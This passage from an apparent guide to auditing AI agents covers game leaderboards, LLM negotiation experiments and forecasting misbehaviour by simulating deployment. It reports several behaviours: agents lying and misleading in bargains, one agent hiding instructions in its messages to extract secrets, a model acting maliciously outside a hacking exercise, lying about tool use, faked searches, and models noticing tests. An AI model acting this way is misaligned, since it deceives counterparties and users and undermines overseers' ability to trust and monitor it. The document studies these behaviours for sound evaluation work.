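The asymptotic kind is much faster, but its 95 percent level is approximate and becomes more accurate with more data. In the simulated leaderboard, it wrongly excluded zero at some point within 5,000 hands for 10.4 percent of entries, about twice the intended 5 percent. An auditor can reduce these errors by waiting longer before the first look or using a stricter error rate, provided they choose these settings before seeing the results. When Li and colleagues chose the settings on one set of simulated Leduc hold'em matches and tested them on another, the error rate was 2 percent or less.

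The asymptotic interval detected a real advantage of 0.1 big blinds a hand in 81 percent of the simulated entries, typically after about 960 corrected hands, and an advantage of 0.2 in all of them. Anyone can recalculate the interval if evaluators publish their stopping rule, their settings and the corrected result of every hand up to the stopping point.

These calculations assume that hands are independent, which is false for an agent that remembers earlier ones. On Kaggle's platform, the models played in blocks of 100 hands and could read the full history of the block. If a model misjudges an opponent early on, the mistake can affect the next 90 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore estimated their margins of error by resampling whole blocks. The 20,000 hands between two models came from only 200 blocks, so they contained less information than 20,000 independent hands would have.

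### The opponents decide the ranking

Even a perfectly precise average score applies only to the opponents in the test. Suppose, for example, that an auditor tests four simple rock-paper-scissors agents against ten opponents, each of which repeats a single move. An agent scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

| Agent | Pool of 5 rock, 3 paper, 2 scissors | Pool of 2 rock, 5 paper, 3 scissors |
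|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Always paper | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Always scissors | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Random, one third each | 0 | 0 |

The always-paper agent ranks first against one pool of opponents and third against the other, and playing a million games would confirm both rankings. The random agent is the only one that no opponent can exploit, but it ranks first against neither pool. A developer could also make always-paper rank first by adding a few near-copies of always-rock to the pool, without changing how always-paper plays.

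Something similar happened in the Kaggle poker tournament. Grok 4 came third of the ten models, winning 27 big blinds per 100 hands, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It placed that high because of large wins in favourable pairings. For example, it won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest model overall. GPT-5 mini won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places above it. Someone who expects to face opponents like Gemini 3 Pro would learn little from the overall table.

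GPT-5.2's first place is more robust because the model beat each of the others in 57 to 76 percent of matches. It would have a winning record against any mixture of the nine, though it might not always come first. An auditor should publish the result against each opponent as well as the average, so that readers can make this kind of check.

Smaller studies have too few games to support such comparisons. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 100 games per pairing. In Leduc hold'em, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips from two trained programs and lost 22 and 24 to two others. If single games vary about as much as in Burch and colleagues' equilibrium matches, luck alone could shift each total by about 69 chips either way, or somewhat less with the study's mirrored deals. The pattern may be real, but no result on its own is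 clearly different from zero.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) put seven models at one table for 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips, a clear profit even with a margin of error of about $9,900, based on the spread between sessions. Grok 4 came second with a profit of $3,705, well within its margin of about $6,300. Opus ranked only fifth on the average of nine measures of poker skill, such as bet sizing and reading opponents. On this evidence, the skill scores can't substitute for results against actual opponents.

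### Ten models in five games

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) studied how many repetitions a comparison needs. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Every pairing played each of five simple two-player games 300 times.

On question-answering benchmarks, about five repetitions make estimates considerably more stable. In the games tested, the share of differences between models that a statistical test could detect kept growing until about 150 repetitions, though the number needed varied a lot by game. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, 20 repetitions were enough to rank 95 percent of pairs of models in the same order as the full data. Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, needed 200 because nearly all the models spread their troops evenly and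 so differed little.

Larger models did only slightly better overall, with a correlation of 0.37 between size and score. Size helped most in Cournot duopoly (0.66) and hardly at all in Stag Hunt (0.12), a game about trusting a partner. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. A model with 3 billion parameters did this and outscored models up to 23 times its size.

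Related models can also play in opposite ways. In Chicken, each player either dares or swerves. Daring gives the best result if the other player swerves, but if both dare, both get the worst result. IBM's Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters dared in 96 percent of rounds, while the versions with 3 and 30 billion never did. An auditor who had tested only those two would reasonably have expected the 8-billion version to swerve. An agent therefore needs a new test after an update or a switch to a cheaper model in the same family.

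The daring model scored 70 out of 100, compared with 87 for each of its siblings. This ranking also depends on the pool of opponents, because daring is the best possible choice against opponents who always swerve, and the daring model would then outscore its siblings.

### More games or more opponents

Mammadli and colleagues use a formula that separates the noise within each pairing from the variation between opponents. Suppose two agents each play *K* games against each of the same *M* opponents. The smallest true difference that the test will detect four times in five is about

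2.8 × √[(ω² + σ₁²/*K* + σ₂²/*K*)/*M*]

where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each agent's results vary against one opponent, and ω measures how much the gap between the agents varies from opponent to opponent. More games per opponent shrink only the σ terms. More opponents shrink everything.

For example, let scores run from 0 to 1, with both σs at 0.3 and ω at 0.1.

| Opponents | Games against each | Games per agent | Smallest detectable difference |
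|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 150 | 1,200 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 10 | 320 | 0.08 |

With eight opponents, going from 1,200 to 8,000 games barely improves the estimate, while 320 games against 32 opponents give a better estimate than either. This calculation applies to claims about a wider population from which the auditor drew the opponents at random. If the claim covers only the eight opponents tested, ω drops out of the calculation and more games keep improving the estimate.

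The opponents in the test therefore have to match those named in the audit claim. If the claim is about current suppliers, for example, each supplier's results should count in proportion to how often the agent will deal with it. The auditor should fix the opponents and their weights before seeing any results, because it is easy to find a mixture afterwards that makes the agent look good.

### What leaderboards and ladders establish

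Kaggle's leaderboard gives strong evidence about how ten models from early 2026 played poker against each other under one particular prompt, which told them to play a near-equilibrium strategy and depart from it only to exploit an opponent. After every hand, each player saw the other's cards, which made it easier to learn an opponent's habits than in normal poker. The pool contained no specialised poker programs, no people and no opponent that had trained to beat a particular model.

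The rankings don't carry over well even to the platform's other games. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and was one of the two best models in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, but it lost money at poker and finished eighth. GPT-5.2, the poker winner, was fourth in chess. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the poker and Werewolf contests, suggests that Werewolf tests the abilities agents need to work with people and other agents in a company. That may be true, but the leaderboard is not evidence for it because the rankings differ so much between games, so an owner would need results from the work itself.

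Provost and colleagues use one fixed opponent, which beat Slumbot by 0.19 big blinds a hand, instead of a changing pool. This makes scores comparable over time, although an equilibrium opponent does not exploit some flaws.

Public ladders, where a site matches players of similar strength, provide a much more varied pool of opponents. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) entered an agent on the ladder of Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. Over two months, the agent topped all ten weekly standings and won 82.5 percent of 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

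The agent's 82.5 percent win rate depends on which opponents the site paired it with. It won 88 percent of games against people rated below 80 but 70 percent against those rated 100 or more. The strongest players won about a quarter of their games against it. Its lead over the human players is still convincing, because it won clearly more than half its games in every rating band. Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman based on these records, which is reasonable if the word means better than the people who played it.

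The record is weaker evidence of how the agent would do against opponents who prepare specifically for it. One of the top two players played it 256 times and so had a chance to look for weaknesses, but people apparently played KataGo for years without discovering its trouble with rings of stones. Straka and colleagues report wins over people and earlier bots, but no results against an opponent trained to beat the finished agent. Training such an opponent would take fairly little computation. Their agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. If the search for weaknesses took the same share of training computation as the successful Go attacks, roughly 5 to 25 percent, it would need about one and a half to seven days on a single graphics processor.

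## Testing agents that bargain and trade

A win rate is a poor measure of a negotiator, because both sides can gain and both can leave with nothing. The agents also talk, so one may mislead the other. The guaranteed value doesn't help either, since it is zero for good and bad buyers alike. The auditor has to measure several things separately, as a small bargain shows.

### A bargain with two secrets

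Suppose a widget is worth either 90 or 60 to the buyer and costs the seller either 40 or 70. The four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. The buyer states a value of 90 or 60 and the seller simultaneously states a cost of 40 or 70, truthfully or not. If the stated value is above the stated cost, they trade at the midpoint of the two.

Suppose a buyer with a value of 90 faces an honest seller. If the buyer is honest too, it pays 65 when the cost is 40 and 80 when the cost is 70, for an average gain of 17.5. If it states 60 instead, it pays only 50 when the cost is 40 but gets no deal when the cost is 70. Bluffing therefore raises its average gain to 20. A seller with a cost of 40 has the same reason to state 70. If both bluff, they fail to trade and lose a joint gain of 50.

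| Who bluffs when it could pay | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.25 | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| Only the buyer | 12.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Only the seller | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Each side, one time in five | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The total is highest when both agents are honest, but that isn't an equilibrium. The other three rows are equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one two agents will reach. A buyer that always bluffs averages 12.5 against honest sellers and 0 against sellers that always bluff.

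Under a different pricing rule, if only one side states its less favourable figure (60 for the buyer, 70 for the seller), that figure becomes the price. An honest buyer with a value of 90 then pays 65 or 70 and gains 22.5 on average, while a bluffing buyer gains 30 half the time, or 15 on average. Honesty is the better choice whatever the other side does, and every worthwhile deal goes through. The same profit-seeking agent would therefore look dishonest under the original rule and honest under this one.

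Such a repair isn't always available. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) points out that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no trading rule guarantees every worthwhile deal when both sides have secrets and can walk away.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of the gains | For a buyer, (value − price) / (value − cost) in completed deals |
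| Missed deals | How often talks fail although the value exceeds the cost |
| False statements made | Statements that contradict what the agent knows, such as an invented cost |
| False statements believed | How far the price moves when the other side adds a false statement to an otherwise identical bargain |
| Breaches of instructions | Deals beyond the owner's limit, or disclosures the owner forbade |

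In a simulation, the auditor sets both private figures and so can calculate all five. Real suppliers keep their costs secret, so the auditor can only estimate the share of the gains and the missed deals.

An agent can do well on one measure at the expense of another. In a competition run by MIT researchers, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, one entry was told to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents kept walking away from it, and it ended up with little, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Scoring it only on its share of the deals it closed would have been misleading.

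Delay can cost money too. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment, in which only the buyer knew the state of demand. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 at equilibrium. Under the experiment's delay costs, this wasted 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains. The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. For a weak model, automatically checking the profit of each deal matters more than negotiating skill.

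There is no agreed standard for how trusting an agent should be. Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how wary its agents should be of the AI on the other side and when they should check with their users, according to a Financial Times report that Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) summarises.

### Whether knowing more helps

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had pairs of agents bargain over ten cheap goods. For a kilo of rice, for example, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously submitted an offer and a message. Once the buyer's offer reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers. Sometimes both agents knew both limits, sometimes only one did, and sometimes each knew only its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5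 and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B each played 320 bargains against a copy of itself.

With all five models, the agent that did not know both limits took most of the gain, although in theory the side that knows both should. The buyer got between 58 and 70 percent when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got between 62 and 68 percent when only the buyer did. The uninformed agent tended to open with an ambitious figure, and the informed one made concessions towards it.

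The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2 scored their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. They averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, close to "misleading but technically true". On a similar scale for credulity, the uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, which is slightly trusting. The uninformed agents still got the better price, so an auditor who saw only the credulity scores would have misjudged which side was losing money.

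In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a supplier did best when it knew the most a buyer would pay. The supplier's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit 120 in the first setting, and 70 and 150 in the second. They told the supplier progressively more: nothing about the buyer, then a vague hint of urgency, then that the buyer was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and finally the exact limit. When the supplier knew the limit, its share of the gap between cost and limit peaked at 56 percent in the first setting and 68 percent in the second. Those shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, compared with 80 and 110 for an even split.

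Partial knowledge had no consistent effect. The vague hint lowered the supplier's share in one setting and raised it in the other. When the supplier knew that the buyer had no alternative but didn't know the limit, the agreement rate in the second setting fell to almost zero.

The order of play may not explain why the two experiments disagree. Huang and colleagues' supplier opened every round and could set a high starting point, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they tried alternating offers in preliminary runs. The disagreement could be due to chance, because Huang and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and even three failures in three runs would be compatible with a true agreement rate of up to 63 percent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had 80 bargains for each model and information condition, so their evidence is much stronger for the kind of bargain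 they studied. A firm that wants to know how much a leak of its price limit would cost should still test its own agent against sellers who know the limit and sellers who don't.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it only for its own share of the gain from trade. Training the buyer lowered prices by about 45 percent of the available gain in the condition it trained on. Training the seller raised them by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the algorithm. With the 47 percent increase, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by trading.

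Honesty also fell, by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller, although the reward had no term for lying. A model trained against itself in both roles closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14 percent of the possible gain.

In an example from this joint training, the trained and untrained agents wrote nearly identical pleasantries, but the trained agent made offers beyond the other side's limit. A monitor that reads messages for threats or lies could easily miss this. The model was small and trained with its written reasoning switched off, so the effects may not be the same size in larger agents. Even so, their direction is a good reason to repeat the honesty tests after any training that rewards profit.

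### The same model under different rules

Customers often know less than their mechanic or doctor about what they need, and they may never find out whether they got it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 in every role. Each market had four experts and four consumers. A consumer's problem was equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts could tell which. A major treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a minor one cost 2 and solved only a small problem. Consumers gained 10 from a solved problem and 1.6 from staying out of the market.

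Erlei and Meub varied the rules. With no rule, an expert could give the minor treatment and charge for the major one. Under "verifiability", experts had to charge for the treatment they gave. Under "liability", they had to solve the problem. Erlei and Meub also either gave the expert no goal or told it to maximise its own payoff, care only about fairness, or maximise the joint payoff. They ran each of the 12 combinations in 50 one-round markets.

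With no rule, consumers took part only when the experts were told to maximise the joint payoff. Under a liability rule, all consumers took part. Experts without a stated goal planned to cheat as consistently as those told to maximise their own payoff. Instructions to be fair or to maximise the joint payoff removed most of the cheating.

The consumers mainly looked at price. Under verifiability, experts without a stated goal charged about 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one. These prices leave a margin of 2 on the minor treatment and 1 on the major, so a profit-seeking expert will always choose the minor one. A consumer who worked this out would expect 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 and stay out, but every GPT-5.1 consumer entered.

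Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets without liability in each condition, each lasting 16 rounds. In some markets, consumers could recognise individual experts from round to round, so experts could build a reputation. The table shows how much each market gained compared with everybody staying out, as a share of the possible gain. The human figures come from a 2011 laboratory experiment with nearly the same set-up.

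| Who plays | No rule | Verifiability | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13% | 34% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 47% | 9% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 89% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 87% | 95% | 85% |

Verifiability more than doubled the gains among humans but cut them by four-fifths among agents without a stated goal. Reputation helped those agents, but it hurt the market when the experts' instructions included one more sentence telling them to maximise their own payoff. Consumers in that market kept coming back and earned about half what they would have earned by staying out. An auditor who used the human results to predict whether a rule would protect customers would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

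### Reputation and deposits

Online marketplaces rely on ratings to keep sellers honest. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, with GPT-4o acting as both buyers and sellers. The platform fixed the prices. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item advertised honestly, $1 on a low-quality item advertised honestly, and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. The buyer lost $4 when deceived in this way.

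In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant, a deposit of $8 on a high-quality listing. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the listing and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *c*, lying earns the seller 6 − 8*c* dollars on average, which is more than the $4 from honesty only when *c* is below one quarter.

Warrants reduced the average number of misdescribed items sold per run from 46 to 14. Sellers' total profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625, and buyers' gains rose from 776 to 1,485. Each condition had only five runs, and with ratings alone the number of misdescribed items varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 21.5), so the exact size of the fall in cheating is less clear than the improvement in both sides' earnings.

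Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. In the market with only ratings, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating no longer matters, and 63 percent of responses showed an intention to start again under a new identity. These stated plans are weaker evidence than the sellers' actions, which included no surge in low-quality items at the end. The number of such items on offer stayed between 10 and 13 a round from the second round onwards.

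The researchers then put sellers under financial pressure, for example with messages about a price war. Even without warrants, the number of misdescribed items per run fell from the original 46 to between 7 and 10. Sellers could also message each other in these runs, but not in the original ones, so it isn't clear what caused the drop. During the price war, warrants made almost no difference to cheating (8.0 misdescribed items compared with 9.8), although both sides still earned more with them.

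*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an unaudited figure of over $3 million in trades between agents on one real platform that had no deposits held by a third party and no check on delivery.

### Carrying a result to another market

An agent's counterpart affects the outcome of a negotiation as much as the rules do. In Liang and Xu's experiment, when models from the same provider negotiated with each other, buyers got 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. When the strongest models from different providers negotiated, swapping the buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Despite its general ability, the strongest Qwen model got only 27 percent of the gain when selling to other providers' models.

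When GPT-5-mini agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 percent. The patience levels set for each side in the prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experiment produced by design.

A measured share of 60 percent therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions, market rules and counterpart tested, and changing any of these requires a new test. A price limit enforced by code still applies after such a change.

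The auditor can test how fragile a result is by varying these conditions. Two sets of rules, two sets of instructions and four counterpart models make 16 combinations, or 1,280 bargains at 80 per combination. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran this many with commercial models for roughly $1,000, including the cost of the judge. The worst of the 16 results deserves as much attention as the average, since the firm may not be able to choose its counterparts. If agents set prices repeatedly in the same market, the auditor also has to look for collusion.

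### What simulated markets leave out

Miceli-Barone and colleagues, Erlei and Meub, and Lei and colleagues all had the same model play both sides of each market, which hides differences in skill. When a model bargains with a copy of itself, the two shares of every completed deal add up to one, so its average share across both roles has to be close to one half. The five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested had averages within 0.01 of each other. Their results show how honesty and information affect a bargain, but they can't be used to rank the models as negotiators.

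Every bargain in that experiment also had room for a deal, so agreement rates of 97.5 percent and above don't show whether an agent would walk away when it should. A test set needs some cases like the buyer with a value of 60 and the seller with a cost of 70, where the correct outcome is no deal.

The honesty scores depend on the judge, GPT-5.2, which scored all five models, including itself. It had both limits, so it could check a false claim about a price, but whether an agent was withholding information or misleading its opponent is a matter of interpretation. Auditors can rely less on the judge by using code to compare every stated figure with the true one, and by having people score a sample of the conversations to see how often the judge errs.

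Real counterparties also bargain repeatedly. The agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargains had no memory of earlier bargains, whereas a supplier who negotiates every month can try a different story each time and keep the one that works. Real counterparties aren't limited to persuasion, either. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in the MIT competition got its opponents to reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages.

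### Evidence from real trades

In the main run of the employee market that Anthropic held in December 2025, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across all four runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the weaker one and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. On a 7-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals at 4.05 with the stronger model and 4.06 with the weaker one. Testers evidently need to measure the prices agents get, because owners may not complain when a weaker agent gets them a worse deal.

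Some false statements served no obvious purpose. One agent invented a story about having just moved house while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog. A test that checks only for lies about prices would miss false statements like this one.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) found something similar when agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, agents told to be ruthless scored 0.02 points higher than those told to be cooperative, while the stronger model scored 0.12 points higher than the weaker one.

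This seems to contradict the simulations, where instructions changed almost everything. The results probably differ because Anthropic's participants mostly asked their agents to bargain in a certain manner, while Erlei and Meub changed the agent's goal and Liang and Xu changed how much the agent lost by waiting. An auditor should therefore test changes to goals and deadlines before changes of tone.

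Project Swap also found that agents knew too little about what their owners wanted, a problem separate from bargaining skill. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent ranked pairs of books in the owner's order 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent could therefore win a good share of the gains by its own estimate and still get the wrong book for its owner. This poor knowledge of owners' preferences was the main reason the market fell short.

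These participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat each other. By contrast, when an AI agent ran a shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists there talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). An auditor can run a similar test before release by giving a group of inventive people a copy of the agent, a few weeks and a reward for every dollar they talk it out of.

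## Forecasting behaviour after release

Suppose a group like the Journal's reporters can't make the purchasing agent fail, and a million automated trials find no failures either. After release, the agent will still receive far more inputs than anyone tested. The auditor can calculate how many failures could still occur after a clean test, but the answer holds only while the inputs come from the same source as the test inputs.

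### What a clean test shows

If the agent fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a million clean trials the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in a million. At that rate, ten billion uses would produce about 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure over the same number of uses, the auditor would need about 30 billion clean trials.

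A single firm should expect fewer bad purchases. If its agent made none in 10,000 trials and makes 100 purchases a day after release, it should make at most about 11 bad ones a year on average.

A trial counts as clean only if the grader would have noticed a failure. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. An auditor who runs 1,000 scenarios 1,000 times each has a million trials but only 1,000 independently drawn scenarios. Even if the auditor sees no failures, the agent could still fail every time in up to 3 out of every 1,000 scenarios.

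The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with very hard hacking exercises and two planted services that the model could attack to cheat. Astra never attacked them, but OpenAI notes that this does not establish how it would behave elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute also simulated hard hacking exercises, but with internet access apparently left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Adding a few words to rule out internet access more explicitly reduced this to 2 of 500.

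### When an opponent repeats the failing input

A failure rate, like the 1 percent in the coding-assistant example, is an average over inputs, so very different agents can have the same rate. One agent might have a 3-in-a-million chance of overpaying whatever the seller writes. Another might always overpay when it receives one of a few particular messages, which make up 3 in a million of the messages sellers normally send. Both agents fail equally often with ordinary sellers, and you can't distinguish them by running a million trials with a new message each time.

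A seller looking for a weakness gets almost nothing from the first agent, since 1,000 messages give only a 0.3 percent chance of one success. Against the second agent, a seller who tries messages at random needs about 333,000 attempts on average to find one that works, but can then use it in every deal. If each attempt costs a cent and the message adds $25 to the price of a widget, the search costs about $3,300, which the seller recovers after about 130 sales. A directed search, like the ones that found KataGo's weaknesses, would probably cost less.

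The bound of 3 in a million is still correct for ordinary messages, but this seller no longer sends them.

### Simulating a deployment

For ordinary use, the best test inputs come from ordinary use. OpenAI has used this idea to forecast how often new ChatGPT models will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

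1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those after release.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
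5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

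The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent), while OpenAI's existing test, a collection of difficult prompts, got it right in 7 (54 percent). Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the difficult prompts, so the test gave no direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the existing test seven times.

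Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

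In a test that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance, the simulation did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same (*p* = 0.66). It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. It was also more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

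| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. The simulation also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and pretends to have run a search, would fall by 85 percent. It more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. An auditor can work with the median error, but needs some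 margin for the occasional very large miss.

The audit in step 3 would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. After the release of GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If one occurred in 0.003 percent of replies, it should have appeared about 20 times in that sample, and almost certainly at least ten. Williams and colleagues therefore conclude that no new kind occurred more often than this, assuming their audit detects anything that appears ten times. The evidence for that assumption is thin because it comes mainly from one case, calculator hacking. For forecasts made before release, OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

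### Why the simulations missed

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Because these were the right inputs, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment, which accounted for most of the largest errors. They suspect the cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from what ChatGPT used, and have since fixed the problem.

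OpenAI also compared GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour on GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated behaviour on its own conversations. The difference measures how much the inputs had changed, partly because of the release itself. OpenAI expects any release to change what people ask, especially if they adapt to what a new model can do. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

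That is reassuring for a chatbot, but the comparison covers only the second and third weeks after release. It also excludes business accounts and the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Suppliers who deal with a purchasing agent every month have more time and more reason to adapt.

Forecasts can be made from public conversations instead of private ones, but they are less accurate. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT data. An outside auditor can therefore make a rough forecast without access to the developer's records.

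Another advantage of real conversations is that models seldom mistake them for tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests. In its reasoning, it considered how it might be graded or monitored in 0.12 percent of real conversations, while the figure for conventional tests ranged from 0.84 to 76 percent.

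### Simulating agents that act

An agent that sends emails and edits files is harder to simulate than a chatbot, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the auditor wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated run picked the simulated one as real 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

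OpenAI later simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original runs, which came from a mix of models. The gap between Astra and Sol did not narrow when OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, but the simulation was clearly less convincing to Astra than ordinary chats had been to GPT-5.2.

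The seller is the hardest part of a purchasing agent's negotiations to simulate. If the old agent offered 55 and the seller asked for 70, the record doesn't show how the seller would have responded to an offer of 50. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply per conversation. In a negotiation, this would show how the new agent answers a seller's fifth message, for example, but the seller wrote that message to the old agent, and the new one might have closed the deal by then. The auditor can use this method to forecast individual replies, such as how often the agent invents a competing offer, but forecasting the final price also requires a model of the seller.

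### Forecasting rarer failures from near misses

A simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred million. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that ten billion conversations would contain about a hundred such failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed forecasting these failures from near misses.

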